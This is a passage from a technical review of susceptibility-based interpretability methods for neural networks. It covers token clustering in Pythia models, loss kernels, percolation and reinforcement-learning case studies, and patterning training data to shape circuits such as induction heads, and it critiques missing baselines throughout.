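| a₂b₂ | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| a₁b₂ | 0.71 | −0.71 |
| a₂b₁ | 0.87 | −0.87 |

The first two rows are identical because two minus signs cancel, so only the mixed terms can separate the tokens. Pythia-14M does separate them, with several clusters for capitalized words after a full stop and a different cluster for newlines.

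The expansion would hold for any complete set of patterns, so it can't show by itself that modes cause the clusters. A direct test would compare measured clusters with known modes, but this isn't possible for ordinary text with long contexts because q(y | x) is unknown.

### How the clustering works

Gordon and colleagues released their paper in January 2026 and presented it at the International Conference on Machine Learning that year. They drew 60,000 tokens, each with its context, from each of 13 parts of the Pile, one of which consists of automatically generated mathematics problems. This gave 780,000 tokens. For each one they estimated the susceptibilities of 32 components of Pythia-14M, then grouped the tokens as follows:

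1. Standardize each column of the response matrix and subtract each row's mean.
2. Connect each token to its 45 nearest neighbours. An edge has weight exp(−d²/(σσ′)), where d is the distance between the two tokens and σ and σ′ are their distances to their own 45th neighbours. This adjusts for regions where tokens are sparse.
3. Pick a random token as a seed and simulate a random walk that starts there, follows the edges, and jumps back to the seed with probability 0.001 at each step. Rank the tokens by how often the walk visits them. The approximation they used ranks about 10,000 tokens per seed.
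4. Consider the top 2 tokens, the top 3 and so on, and keep the set with the lowest conductance.
5. If this set contains more than 99% of the ranked tokens, the seed was in the dense main body of the data. Exclude all the ranked tokens as future seeds. If the set has fewer than 20 tokens, exclude only the seed. Otherwise record the set as a cluster and exclude its tokens as seeds.
6. Repeat until fewer than 0.1% of the tokens remain as possible seeds.

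Conductance measures how poorly a set is separated from the rest of the graph. It is the total weight of the edges leaving the set, divided by the sum of the edge weights at each token in the set, or at each token outside it if that sum is smaller. Suppose the edges inside a set have total weight 45 and those leaving it have total weight 10. Each inside edge counts twice, once at each end, so the conductance is 10/(2 × 45 + 10) = 0.1. A random set has a conductance close to 1.

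The published algorithm sets no upper limit on conductance, so a recorded cluster is the best-separated set around its seed but may not be well separated in absolute terms. Running the same algorithm on shuffled susceptibilities would show how many clusters it finds by chance. Gordon and colleagues do not report this test.

### What the clusters contain

The clusters contain 976 tokens on average. If none overlap, they cover about 64% of the data. Some are broad, such as a cluster of 7,071 prepositions, while others are narrow, such as one of 60 dashes used as separators.

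The same token often falls into different clusters depending on its use:

| Token | Uses with separate clusters |
|---|---|
| Asterisk | Multiplication; marking italics |
| Slash | Fractions; dates; web addresses and file paths |
| Opening parenthesis | Function arguments; labels of multiple-choice options |
| 00 | Minutes in a time; a byte in hexadecimal code |

Different tokens can also share a cluster. One cluster contains the variable names h, u, y, o and w after a multiplication sign, and another contains "will", "must", "should" and "would" after a subject. Opening and closing double quotation marks fall into separate clusters, but one of the closing clusters also includes several tokens that combine the mark with a comma or full stop.

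Gordon and colleagues also describe networks of clusters, imagining a link from one cluster to another if tokens from the first often appear earlier in the contexts of tokens in the second. HTML has clusters for the opening angle bracket, the tag's name, attributes such as "class", the end of the tag, and each part of the matching closing tag. Computer code has clusters for "if (", opening braces and different depths of indentation. The mathematics problems have sets of clusters for openings such as "Let" and "Suppose", for the question, and for the form of the answer.

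Gordon and colleagues found the links by reading the clusters, and they don't report measuring how often one cluster leads to another. They take the links as a sign of interacting structure in the model. But HTML tags have these parts in this order in any document, so the sequence would appear in the clusters even if the network handled each part separately.

A language model, Claude Opus 4.5, wrote the cluster labels, and Gordon and colleagues reviewed them. They also read 30 tokens from each of twelve clusters. In eleven clusters, at least 75% of the tokens clearly shared a theme, and in seven, more than 90% did. The paper's main text describes the twelve clusters as randomly selected, but the researchers had picked some of them as illustrations. The clustering did not use the labels, so they could not have created the groups, but they can still make the groups look tidier than they are.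 One could test for this by showing readers a label and asking them to pick out the cluster's tokens from a mixture.

The 510 clusters also represent fewer than 510 distinct patterns. Two clusters have the same description, the double space between multiple-choice options, and two others contain the separator between Hacker News comments. At least four consist mainly of the word "and". Two clusters have no clear description.

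### Comparison with sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites another network's activations, the numbers passed between its layers, as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. Researchers use these features to interpret networks because many respond to a single recognizable pattern. Susceptibilities use changes in loss instead of activations, so agreement between the two methods would suggest that the patterns do not depend on one method.

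Because no trained autoencoders were available for Pythia-14M, Gordon and colleagues used ones that Lan and colleagues had trained on Pythia-70M, a model five times as large. They used the autoencoders for three layers, each with 32,768 features.

The matching procedure used up to 30 tokens from each cluster, with about 60 tokens of text around each one. A feature counted as active on a token if its activation was at least 0.1 and reached the 90th percentile of its activations in the surrounding text. Features were then ranked by average activation on the cluster's tokens, and the match was the first of the top-ranked features that was active on at least 80% of those tokens. By this rule, 259 of the 510 clusters (50.8%) had a match.

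To check that the matches were specific, they measured how often each matched feature was active on tokens from 20 other clusters. The rate was nearly always below 5%. For example, one feature was active on 90% of the tokens in a cluster of "True" and "False" answers, but on only 0.2% of the tokens from other clusters.

This baseline concerns the features and does not show how often an arbitrary group of tokens would match one. A completely random group would almost never do so. A feature can reach its 90th percentile at only about a tenth of the positions in a text, so the chance that any of the 98,304 features does so on 24 of 30 unrelated tokens is negligible.

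A group of 30 commas from anywhere in the data would be a harder baseline. Many autoencoder features respond to a single token, so groups like this might match as often as the clusters do. Gordon and colleagues do not report a match rate for such groups, so the 50.8% is hard to interpret. It may mainly reflect the many clusters that consist of one repeated token.

Some of the matches also look imprecise. In the full list, one layer-3 feature matches four unrelated clusters: the variable v after "Let", a separator in Enron e-mail addresses, the typesetting command "usepackage", and the letter D at the start of a function name. The feature may respond to formulaic text in general. The specificity check would usually not detect this, because 20 randomly chosen clusters would rarely include any of the other three.

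Gordon and colleagues warn against reading too much into the match rate. Several features are usually active on one token, but their method assigns each token to at most one cluster, so a cluster and a feature could capture different real patterns in the same token. A missing match is therefore weak evidence against a cluster, and the difference in model size weakens it further.

### Larger models

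To test whether the clusters were an accident of one small network, Gordon and colleagues computed susceptibilities for the same tokens in five larger Pythia models and built a new graph for each. They then measured the conductance of the original 510 clusters in these graphs. It was well below 1 in every model, the largest of which has 1.4 billion parameters, so tokens from the same cluster tend to stay close together in the larger models.

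Searching for new clusters in each model gave a less expected result:

| Parameters in the model | Clusters | Components measured |
|---|---|---|
| 14 million | 510 | 32 |
| 31 million | 358 | 56 |
| 70 million | 254 | 56 |
| 160 million | 311 | 158 |
| 410 million | 241 | 410 |
| 1.4 billion | 249 | 410 |

So far, the method seems to lose detail as models grow. A larger model should have learned more patterns, but the method finds fewer, and most of them had already appeared in Pythia-14M. Gordon and colleagues suggest that larger models are harder to sample, that distances are noisier with more components, and that responses to many modes at once may blur the clusters together. These explanations are plausible but untested.

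The low conductance of the original clusters shows that they are not specific to one network. It can't show whether the clusters come from the network or the data, because all the Pythia models use the same tokenizer and were trained on the Pile. The random sets are also a weak comparison, because any group of tokens with the same next token would probably have low conductance too.

### Do the clusters describe the model or its data?

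A cluster of full stops at the end of mathematics problems could mean that Pythia-14M handles them differently from other full stops, or only that they occur in similar text. In the second case, a simple table of word counts might group them just as well.

Gordon and colleagues' main argument for the first reading is that the same token can fall into different clusters and different tokens can fall into the same one. This rules out the simplest alternative, that susceptibilities depend only on the next token. The token still matters a great deal. The average entropy of the next token within a cluster is 1.23, equivalent to about 2.3 equally common tokens if the unit is bits, or 3.4 if it is nats. Michaud and colleagues, who had earlier clustered tokens by the gradients of their losses, also noted that most of their clusters each involved predicting a single token.

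The few tokens before the next token could explain much of the remaining structure. An asterisk between two variables is nearly always multiplication, and the phrase "United States" needs only one word of context. To test this, one could cluster the same 780,000 tokens using only the next token and the two or three before it. If most of the 510 clusters reappeared, we would learn little from them about the network beyond its use of short-range statistics. Gordon and colleagues do not report such a comparison.

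The paper did test whether the shape of the loss matters. Gordon and colleagues set t to zero, so that the sampler drew weights from a plain Gaussian around w*, and repeated the analysis on the same tokens:

| | Usual sampling | Gaussian noise only |
|---|---|---|
| Clusters | 510 | 288 |
| Average cluster size | 976 | 567 |
| Average entropy of the next token | 1.23 | 0.94 |
| Variance in the first principal component | 71% | 87% |

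With Gaussian noise added to the weights, opening and closing quotation marks no longer formed separate clusters. The cluster for the opening brackets of HTML tags also disappeared, although the one for closing tags remained. The shape of the loss therefore adds detail, especially where the same token has different uses. But the noise still produced more than half as many clusters, so a cluster alone is not evidence about the geometry of the loss.

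Both versions used a trained network, so this control does not show what training contributes. The natural comparison is an untrained network, whose weights are random but whose architecture still gives different outputs for different tokens and contexts. That could be enough to produce some clusters. *Part 1* of a LessWrong series on clustering among token activations in transformers found that untrained networks also formed clusters, and did so faster than trained ones. That result doesn't carry over directly to susceptibilities, but it shows why a comparison with an untrained network is needed.

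The 3-million-parameter model provides some of the missing evidence. Its induction patterns separated only later in training. The data stayed the same, so the change must have come from the network. Gordon and colleagues cite this result to support their claim that responses to a mode start near zero and grow as the network learns that mode. They have not published the same analysis for the 510 clusters, although intermediate versions of Pythia-14M are public.

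Another missing comparison is with clusters of plain activations, which take less computation to find because they require no sampling of weights. Gordon and colleagues cite work by Dalvi and colleagues, who found about 1,000 clusters in the activations of the language model BERT and published labels for 183 of them. In *stefanhex's shortform*, stefanhex informally compared clusters with Pythia-70M autoencoders and reported that, on a quick look, the clusters seemed to correspond to related words and contexts. If activation clusters closely matched the 510 susceptibility clusters, susceptibilities would take more computation to find much the same groups. Differences would be more interesting because they could reveal tokens that have similar activations but depend on different weights.

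None of these comparisons would establish Gordon and colleagues' stronger claim that the network uses distinct mechanisms for, say, asterisks that mean multiplication and asterisks that mark italics. To test that claim, researchers would need to disable the components whose susceptibilities differ most between the two clusters, then check whether predictions of one kind of asterisk worsen more than predictions of the other.

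## Tests on systems whose structure is known

Researchers who interpret a cluster or a principal component in a language model usually can't check their interpretation against a known answer. Almost any group of tokens suggests some explanation, and a wrong one can go unnoticed for a long time. If the structure is known, researchers can state in advance what the method should find, and a failure will be clear. How much is known varies. A programmer knows every line of a program, while someone who trains a network on two unrelated tasks knows that the tasks are separate, but the network may still use the same weights for both.

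### A program with two subroutines

Noisy Turing machines are the test systems whose structure is known most completely. In Murfet and Troiani's construction, the weights control how often the machine misreads each entry of its code, so we know exactly which weights belong to which part of the program. A theorem that Elliott and Murfet credit to Salazar, Troiani, Snikkers and Murfet concerns a program in which a controller examines each input and passes it to one of two subroutines.

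If we sort the rows of the response matrix by the subroutine each input needs, and the columns by the subroutine each component belongs to, the off-diagonal blocks pair one subroutine's inputs with the other's components. The theorem limits the rank of these blocks, meaning the number of independent patterns needed to build each one.

| | Components of subroutine 1 | Components of subroutine 2 |
|---|---|---|
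| **Inputs for subroutine 1** | No such limit | Rank at most 2 |
| **Inputs for subroutine 2** | Rank at most 2 | No such limit |

We can see why from the formula for a component's susceptibility. Let z be an input that needs subroutine 1, and let C be a component of subroutine 2. While C's weights vary, the controller keeps its trained weights and sends z to subroutine 1 every time. Changes in C therefore never affect the loss on z, which stays at ℓ_z(w*). The formula then reduces to

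χ_zC = s_C + m_C r_z.

Here m_C is again the component's average excess loss, and s_C also depends only on the component. The number r_z is the average rise in the loss on z when all the weights vary, so it depends only on the input. Each row of the block is the list of s_C values plus a multiple of the list of m_C values, so every row combines the same two patterns. With 100 inputs and 20 components, 140 numbers determine all 2,000 entries.

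We can check the formula against the two-weight model with patterns P and Q. For component b, s = 0.0025 and m = 0.05, and for pattern P, r = 0.1. The formula gives 0.0075, which matches the entry for b and P in the model's response matrix.

As in that model, the off-diagonal entries can be nonzero, so a nonzero susceptibility does not show that a component handles an input. Simple off-diagonal blocks indicate separation, even if the diagonal blocks are complicated. Standardizing the columns preserves the limit because it only shifts and rescales each column. Subtracting row means, as Gordon and colleagues do, can raise the limit to three.

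Separate subroutines imply low rank, but the converse is false, so inferring separate subroutines from low rank is harder. In the 3-million-parameter transformer, one principal component accounted for at least 95% of the variance in each layer, so almost any block of that matrix would be close to rank one. Sampling errors would also give an estimated block full rank, so one would have to look for a sharp drop in its singular values after the second. A trained network also may not divide its weights as cleanly as a program divides its code.

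### Two arithmetic tasks in one network

*The Loss Kernel* tests a simpler prediction on a trained transformer. The loss kernel pairs inputs with other inputs instead of with components:

K(z, z′) = Cov[ℓ_z, ℓ_z′].

This is the Bayesian influence function with its sign reversed. If two tasks use entirely different weights, the kernel between them is exactly zero. The total loss is then a sum of two terms, one for each set of weights, and so is the pull towards w*. The posterior is therefore a product of two distributions, so the two sets of weights vary independently. In the two-weight model, for example, the losses 2a² and 2b² have zero covariance.

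The researchers trained a two-layer transformer on addition and division modulo 97, where numbers wrap around to 0 after 96. They gave each task its own vocabulary to encourage separate mechanisms. Once the network was perfectly accurate on its training data, they computed the kernel for 10,000 inputs, half from each task. Covariances between the tasks were tightly concentrated around zero, and covariances within a task were much larger. A UMAP plot showed one cluster for each task and a small third cluster for divisions of zero, where the answer is always zero.

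A separate analysis used the rise in each input's loss during sampling instead of the kernel. It separated the tasks along a single axis with an AUC of 0.931, meaning that a random addition input and a random division input fell in the right order 93.1% of the time.

These results match the prediction, but the test was easy to pass. The tasks have separate vocabularies, so each has its own embedding weights. Noise in one task's embedding weights changes the losses on that task together without affecting the other task's losses, whatever the layers in between do. The kernel between disjoint mechanisms would also be zero if the sampler drew plain Gaussian noise without using the loss, so the test can't show that the shape of the loss matters. The researchers acknowledge that they don't know whether the network's mechanisms for addition and division are disjoint.

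### Photographs and a hierarchy of categories

The same paper applies the kernel to Inception-v1, an image classifier trained on ImageNet photographs. ImageNet takes its labels from WordNet, a database that arranges English words in a hierarchy where a terrier is a kind of dog and a dog is a kind of mammal. This hierarchy provides a partial check on the kernel's results, since we might expect a network that has learned about animals to treat two breeds of dog more alike than a dog and a castle.

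To measure the agreement, the researchers converted the covariances for 10,000 images into correlations and found each image's 30 most correlated neighbours, excluding images with the same label. They then calculated taxonomic lift, which is the rate at which an image and its neighbour share a category at a given level of WordNet, divided by the rate for the whole dataset. If 60% of the neighbours of dog photographs were mammals, compared with 20% of all images, the lift would be 3. The measured lift was above 1, was greater for images with more specific labels, and peaked for shared categories of intermediate breadth.

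The researchers had to leave out images with the same label because the raw correlations have a flaw. At some settings, noise in the network's final layer raises or lowers the loss on all images with one label together. The researchers could recover the labels perfectly from an untrained network after only ten sampling steps. Leaving out same-label images removes the most direct form of this problem, but the noise could also link two images with different labels if the network's activations for them are similar, as they may be for two breeds of dog. Computing the lift from the activations alone would show how much the kernel adds. The researchers describe the relation between activation similarity and kernel similarity as an open question.

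The agreement also depends on γ, the strength of the pull towards the trained weights. At γ = 100, an image's neighbours tended to share its colours. As γ increased, colour mattered less and the WordNet categories mattered more, and the kernel became stable between about 900 and 1,500. The main experiment used γ = 4,000 and t = 20, so the pull outweighed the loss in every direction with curvature below 200. Similarity by colour and similarity by category may both be real features of the network. Agreement with WordNet can't show which value of γ is right, because WordNet records how people classify things, not how this network does.

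Two other results are more convincing. First, an untrained network's kernel showed almost no structure once the researchers had removed links between images with the same label. During training, animals had begun to separate from objects by step 710, dogs formed a cluster by step 1,388, and finer groups followed. Training must therefore have produced this arrangement. The study of 510 token clusters did not establish that training produced its clusters.

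Second, the researchers planted a known structure by giving 1,000 training images the wrong labels. A network can fit such images only by memorizing them, which should require more precise weights and make the images' losses more sensitive to changes in those weights. The average variance of the loss was 2.14 for mislabelled images and 1.11 for the others, and ranking images by this variance identified the mislabelled ones with an AUC of 0.958. The researchers knew exactly which labels were wrong, but they did not compare this variance with simpler signals, such as the loss itself.

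### Grids with a connected path

The 15-million-parameter transformer in *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* learned from random 16 × 16 grids that percolate, meaning they have a connected path from bottom to top. The researchers know exactly how the data arise because they generate each grid by filling every site independently with probability h, then discard grids without a path. The network receives h and predicts the sites one at a time, starting from the bottom row. The training data cover densities from 0.35 to 0.6 evenly.

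Raising h slightly makes grids with more occupied sites more common. If S(x) is the number of occupied sites in grid x, differentiating the population loss gives

χ(h) = −(1/(h(1 − h))) Cov_w[φ, Cov_x[S(x), ℓ_x(w)]].

The inner covariance is taken over grids and measures whether fuller grids have higher losses when the weights are fixed. The outer covariance is taken over the posterior and measures how this tendency varies with the observable φ, here the average loss at density h.

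The overall susceptibility was negative below a density of about 0.475, the middle of the training range, and positive above it. It approached zero at all densities as training continued. The researchers interpret this as calibration, with the network fitting middle densities best early in training and the whole range later. The result has little to do with percolation, because most sites don't affect whether a path exists, and these sites dominate the loss.

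This effect may be stronger because the network receives h as an input, which the formula holds fixed while the grids change. The susceptibility therefore describes grids slightly denser than their stated density, which is a direct test of calibration.

To isolate percolation, the researchers restricted the loss in the inner covariance to critical sites. A site is critical if it must be occupied for the grid to percolate, given the sites that the network has already seen. For instance, if the first 15 sites in the bottom row are empty, the last one must be occupied. To find critical sites, one empties a site, fills every later site and checks whether a path still exists. If it doesn't, the site is critical. (The paper's appendix states this last condition the wrong way round, presumably by mistake.)

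The susceptibility at critical sites was positive at every density and largest for sparse grids. A shift towards sparser grids should therefore lower the average loss by improving predictions at critical sites, which is why sparse grids were predicted to speed up learning.

To test the prediction, the researchers retrained the network with densities drawn in proportion to exp(αh). A negative α favours sparse grids. At α = −10, for example, a density of 0.35 would be 12 times as likely as one of 0.6. They then gave each network the lower half of each of 16,384 grids, drawn evenly from all densities, and had it fill in the upper half. The score was the average height of the tallest connected cluster, which is 16 if every completed grid percolates. By this score, the prediction held for both sparse and dense grids.

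This is stronger evidence than a match with a known category, because the researchers changed the training data and observed the effect. The next question is whether one needed susceptibilities to make the prediction. The researchers compared three simpler diagnostics:

| Diagnostic | Result |
|---|---|
| Loss at each density | Did not rise or fall steadily with density |
| Size of the loss gradient | Noisy, with no consistent order |
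| Dot product of the loss gradient with the gradient at critical sites | Consistent order by density, but changed sign twice while the network was learning percolation |

The dot product ordered the densities consistently and needs no posterior sampling, so susceptibilities have a modest advantage over it. The other two comparisons are not quite fair, since neither diagnostic uses the critical sites. The loss at critical sites alone would have been a better baseline. The number of critical sites in a grid would be even simpler. Sparse grids that percolate have few alternative routes, so they probably contain more critical sites, and counting them might have led to the same prediction.

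The sampling settings make this a better test of the loss's shape than the language-model experiments. With t = 50 and γ = 0.5, the loss outweighs the pull wherever the curvature is above 0.01.

### Particles that collide

Many datasets have no natural parameter like h. The percolation researchers therefore propose choosing a measurable property ψ of each example and weighting the data by it:

q_h(x) ∝ q(x) exp(hψ(x)).

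A small positive h makes examples with a large ψ more common. At h = 0, the susceptibility is the negative of the posterior covariance between φ and Cov_x[ψ(x), ℓ_x(w)], which has the same nested form as before.

The researchers tried this on a simulation of 64 round particles that fall and collide in a box. A transformer with about 433,000 parameters predicts where the particles will be a moment later. It processes each particle separately, and only its attention heads pass information between particles, so the heads must help predict collisions. They used the total collision force as ψ and treated all the attention heads as one component.

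The heads' susceptibility was positive early in training, then quickly became negative as the error on colliding particles fell sharply. The researchers conclude that the network had been poorly suited to states with many collisions and became well suited to them. The two-pattern model, in which the susceptibility was negative for the pattern that constrained the weight more than average, suggests a slightly different interpretation. On this interpretation, the sign changed when states with many collisions began to constrain the heads more than other states did, as one would expect once the heads handle collisions.

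The susceptibility of the whole network stayed flat, with no clear change of sign. Detecting the change therefore required restricting the measurement to the right component, and a researcher who did not know which one to measure could have missed it. A comparison with the feed-forward layers would help show that the signal is specific to the heads. The susceptibility also gave no information about timing beyond what the collision error already provided.

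### An agent in a gridworld

*Interpreting Reinforcement Learning Agents with Susceptibilities* (Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues, 2026) extends the method to reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from rewards instead of correct answers. The agent is a mouse that looks for cheese on an 11 × 11 grid and earns more reward the sooner it reaches it. The grid is so small that one can calculate what the agent does from every starting position.

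Regret, the best achievable average reward minus the agent's average reward, replaces loss, and starting positions replace tokens. The posterior favours weights that are close to the trained weights and have low regret. A susceptibility measures how a component would respond if the agent started more often from one arrangement of mouse and cheese. The network has six components: three convolutional blocks that process the image of the grid, two fully connected layers, and an output layer.

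In the main experiment, the cheese was always in the top-left corner in 40% of episodes and could be anywhere in the other 60%. Training went through three phases:

1. The mouse moves up or left at random and ignores the cheese.
2. It goes to the top-left corner, passing through the cheese if the cheese lies on a shortest path.
3. It goes straight to the cheese, wherever that is.

In phase 1, most of the variation in the susceptibilities came from the fully connected layers, while from phase 2 onwards most of it came from the convolutional blocks. This makes sense, since the phase 1 agent ignores the grid and so doesn't need image processing.

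Elliott and colleagues also argue that the phase 1 susceptibilities show some latent understanding of the grid, because they distinguish starts where the mouse can reach the cheese from starts where it can't. This argument is weak because an agent that moves up and left at random collects reward from some starts and not others, so its regret would respond differently to those starts even if the network represented nothing about the cheese.

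A smaller group of phase 1 states led to a better test. In these states the cheese is next to the top-left corner and the mouse starts on the adjoining wall, so moving up and left takes it to the corner, one step from the cheese. The phase 1 agent earns no reward in these states, yet their susceptibilities were unusually large, probably because a slight tendency to step away from the corner would bring a reward. Elliott and colleagues suspected that these states help the agent progress from phase 2 to phase 3, so they trained about 100 agents without them. As a control, they trained others without the mirror-image states at the opposite corner.

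| States removed from training | Reached phase 3 by step 5,000 | Reached phase 3 by the end |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 91.4% |
| Mirror-image states | 37.0% | 89.0% |
| States with large susceptibilities | 18.0% | 67.0% |

The removed states mattered, but nothing in the phase 1 agent's behaviour distinguished them from other states. As with percolation, the test confirmed a prediction about training, but the researchers did not check whether a simpler measure would have identified the same states.

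### What the policy did not show

By phase 3 the agent's policy, the rule that determines its actions, was nearly optimal from every direction, but the susceptibilities still fell into two clusters. One contained the starts that phase 2 agents could already solve, with the mouse to the right of the cheese, below it, or both, and the other contained the rest. During phase 3 the clusters gradually merged, and the typical size of the susceptibilities fell from 0.0119 to 0.0022. The local learning coefficient also fell, while the policy barely changed. Elliott and colleagues suggest that the network first used different internal methods for the two groups and then simplified them.

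A similar difference appeared even when the cheese was equally likely to be anywhere. In 79% of 101 such training runs, one or two of the four main directions had distinctly lower susceptibilities at step 2,000. The directions with lower susceptibilities varied between runs and depended mainly on the initial weights.

To check that these differences affect how the network works, Elliott and colleagues used activation steering, which means changing a network's activations and observing the effect on its output. They recorded the activations for a position, moved the cheese to the mirror-image position on the other side of the mouse, and recorded them again. They then shifted the original activations towards the mirrored ones until the agent no longer preferred a step towards the cheese. A direction that needs a larger shift is more resistant to steering.

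At the second fully connected layer, the directions that stood out needed a larger shift than the others in 76% of 79 runs. The average difference was 0.076, on a scale where 1 is the full distance to the mirrored activations. The third convolutional block and the first fully connected layer gave similar results. The second convolutional block showed no clear difference, and in the first, the directions that stood out needed a slightly smaller shift than the others.

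The researchers could also influence which direction stood out. When they replaced 30% of the training starts with ones where the mouse was directly to the right of the cheese, that direction alone stood out in 77% of 100 runs, compared with about 15% normally. Because steering does not depend on posterior sampling, these checks are good evidence that the early clusters correspond to a difference in how the network processes positions.

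The agreement did not hold later in training. By the end, the same criterion identified distinct directions in only 2 of 97 runs with evenly placed cheese, but the directions that had stood out early were still harder to steer. The average difference had grown from 0.076 to 0.127. Merged clusters therefore do not necessarily mean that the network has begun to process the directions alike.

A second set of runs, with the cheese fixed in the corner half the time, raised another problem. Starts to the right of the cheese or below it were harder to steer than starts to the left or above, even in runs where the susceptibilities did not single them out. The difference does not appear to be left over from phase 2, because at the start of phase 3 it was larger in agents that had skipped phase 2 (0.193) than in agents that had gone through it (0.111). Elliott and colleagues have no explanation for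 the difference, and they accept that susceptibilities capture only part of what steering detects.

They also tried to alter the distance between the phase 3 clusters through patterning, which uses the response matrix to choose a change in the training data. This informal attempt gave no clear results.

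## Choosing training data to strengthen or weaken a circuit

Patterning uses the response matrix in reverse. It starts with a desired response and calculates a change to the training data that should produce it. Researchers can then train a network on the changed data and check whether the desired structure forms.

### Inverting the response matrix

Let X be the response matrix, arranged as Elliott and Murfet arrange it, with a row for each component and a column for each kind of data. Let s be the list of data changes. If we absorb the constant factors into X, the components' posterior averages change by

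dμ = X s.

Suppose there are two heads and two text collections:

| | More of collection 1 | More of collection 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Head 1** | 1.25 | 0.75 |
| **Head 2** | 0.75 | 1.25 |

Adding one unit of each collection raises both heads' averages by 2. Adding one unit of collection 1 and removing one unit of collection 2 raises head 1's average by 0.5 and lowers head 2's by 0.5. The multipliers 2 and 0.5 are the singular values of the matrix. A singular value decomposition pairs patterns of data with patterns of response in this way for any matrix.

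To find the change in data that produces a desired response, we divide the response by its multiplier. Raising both heads' averages by 1 requires adding 0.5 units of each collection. Raising head 1's average by 1 and lowering head 2's by 1 requires adding 2 units of collection 1 and removing 2 units of collection 2, a change four times as large. To raise only head 1's average by 1, we combine half of each solution, adding 1.25 units of collection 1 and removing 0.75 units of collection 2.

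A real response matrix has far more columns than rows, so many data changes would produce the same response. The pseudo-inverse, X†, gives the one with the smallest sum of squares. For instance, if neither head responded to a third collection, the pseudo-inverse would not change that collection's weight.

Reweighting the data cannot always produce the response we want. In the model with two weights, a and b, whose response matrix had entries of ±0.0075, one singular value is zero, so reweighting the patterns P and Q can lower one component's average only by raising the other's, at least to first order. If we ask for an impossible response, the pseudo-inverse gives the reweighting that comes closest to producing it.

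Applying the result means multiplying the loss on training example i by the weight 1 + εs_i, where the s_i sum to zero and ε sets the strength of the change. A large ε can make some weights negative.

### Weak directions and ridge regularization

Dividing by a small singular value also magnifies errors. If sampling noise changes the estimate of the smaller singular value from 0.5 to 0.4, its reciprocal rises from 2 to 2.5, and the data change in that direction becomes 25% too large. The same error in the larger singular value raises its reciprocal only from 0.50 to 0.53. The problem is worst when a singular value should be zero but noise makes it 0.01, because the pseudo-inverse then multiplies the component in that direction by 100 instead of setting it to zero.

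Ridge regularization limits the damage by replacing 1/σ, the reciprocal of each singular value, with σ/(σ² + λ). With λ = 0.25 the multipliers become:

| Singular value | Pseudo-inverse | Ridge |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.47 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 1 |
| 0.4 | 2.5 | 0.98 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 0.04 |

The ridge inverse is biased. In the example, it would produce 94% of a response that the two heads share, but only half of one in which they move in opposite directions. Elliott and Murfet show that for a fixed λ, the ridge inverse of the estimated matrix converges to that of the true matrix, which need not happen with the pseudo-inverse. This guarantee has the same weakness as their theorem about susceptibilities, because for observables based on excess loss, both ridge inverses shrink to zero as t grows.

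In the 3-million-parameter transformer, according to *Patterning*, the first two principal components of the susceptibilities account for 95.75% and 2.24% of the variance. Singular values are proportional to the square roots of these shares, so the first is about 6.5 times the second. The first component is a response shared by all the heads, while the induction circuit shows up in the weaker second component. Changing the circuit therefore takes a data change about 6.5 times as large as the one needed for a shared response of the same size.

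### Reweighting induction patterns

George Wang and Murfet released *Patterning* in January 2026 and presented it at the International Conference on Machine Learning that year. Their first target was the second principal component, which contrasts the induction circuit with the other heads. When the target is a single response pattern, the pseudo-inverse gives the data pattern paired with it, so each token's weight should change in proportion to its score on that component.

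The researchers used the original network to compute these scores for about 4,000 training steps' worth of text. Strongly negative scores mostly belonged to induction patterns. In a scientific abstract about mice that lack a certain enzyme, rare biological terms had strongly negative scores only from their second appearance onwards.

Tokens with scores below −2 received a weight a, and tokens with scores above 0 kept a weight of 1. Between these scores the weight changed linearly, so with a = 4 a token with a score of −1 had a weight of 2.5. The researchers trained four new networks for each of four values of a. Training repeated the text and ran for up to about 20,000 steps, well past the point where the circuit normally forms.

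| Weight a | Effect on induction heads | Variance in the second component (one network) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Almost none formed | 0.98% |
| 1 | Usually one, sometimes two | 2.96% |
| 2 | Formed earlier and became stronger | 2.88% |
| 4 | Formed earlier and became stronger, often three | 2.16% |

The strength of an induction head was measured by how much it attended to the token that followed the earlier occurrence of the current token. This measure does not depend on posterior sampling. Previous-token heads showed a similar pattern.

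The experiment is good evidence that the tokens with strongly negative scores help to cause the circuit, but weaker evidence for the formula. The researchers changed the weights on only one side of the component, whereas the exact solution would also have moved the weights of word ends, at the other extreme, in the opposite direction. The formula also describes a small change around a finished network, so it can't be used to predict when a circuit will form in a new one. It doesn't determine which direction along the component means "more circuit" either, so the researchers inferred this from the kind of tokens at each end.

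The response to a was far from linear. At a = 0, the heads' average susceptibilities to induction patterns were about a tenth as large as at a = 1, but at a = 2 and a = 4 their final values were only slightly larger than at a = 1. The variance in the second component did not rise with a.

The only control was the set of networks with a = 1, which were trained on the same text repeated in the same way. This rules out repetition as the cause, but it does not show whether susceptibilities chose the tokens better than a simpler method would have. Induction patterns have an explicit definition, so a program could find the repeated pairs directly, and Lee and colleagues had already sped up the formation of induction heads by putting extra weight on such patterns. Calculating the susceptibilities took about 500 times as much computation as training the network. That would be worthwhile only if susceptibilities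 worked better than a search for repeated pairs, or if they could find patterns that nobody knew to look for.

The intervention had side effects. On the original text, the networks with a = 1 had the lowest loss and those with a = 0 the highest. Removing the induction tokens also changed the heads' susceptibilities to word parts, word ends, numbers and opening brackets.

The researchers also designed two edits to the training text by hand. First, they replaced every run of spaces with a single space. The network trained on this text no longer had a coherent spacing fin, the structure that orders spaces by the number of spaces before them. Second, they replaced about half of the closing curly brackets with runs of up to 50 such brackets, and a new fin for brackets appeared. The first result is more convincing because they measured that network on the original text, so the change must have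 come from the network. They measured the second network on the edited text, which could have contributed to the new fin. Both experiments suggest that someone who understands a pattern can sometimes change the corresponding structure without inverting a matrix.

### Two rules for balancing parentheses

The second main experiment in *Patterning* was harder because the wanted and unwanted solutions fit the training data equally well. It used a task from Li and colleagues, in which a small transformer decides whether a sequence of up to 40 parentheses is correctly nested. It should accept "(())" and reject "((()". A network can solve the task with either of two rules:

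- **Nested:** accept a sequence if it has equally many opening and closing parentheses and never closes more than it has opened.
- **Equal-Count:** accept a sequence if it has equally many of each, in any order.

The rules disagree on the sequence "())(", which Equal-Count accepts and Nested rejects. Li and colleagues left all such sequences out of the training data, so both rules classify every training example correctly. A network's accuracy on the excluded sequences is close to 1 if it has learned Nested and close to 0 if it has learned Equal-Count.

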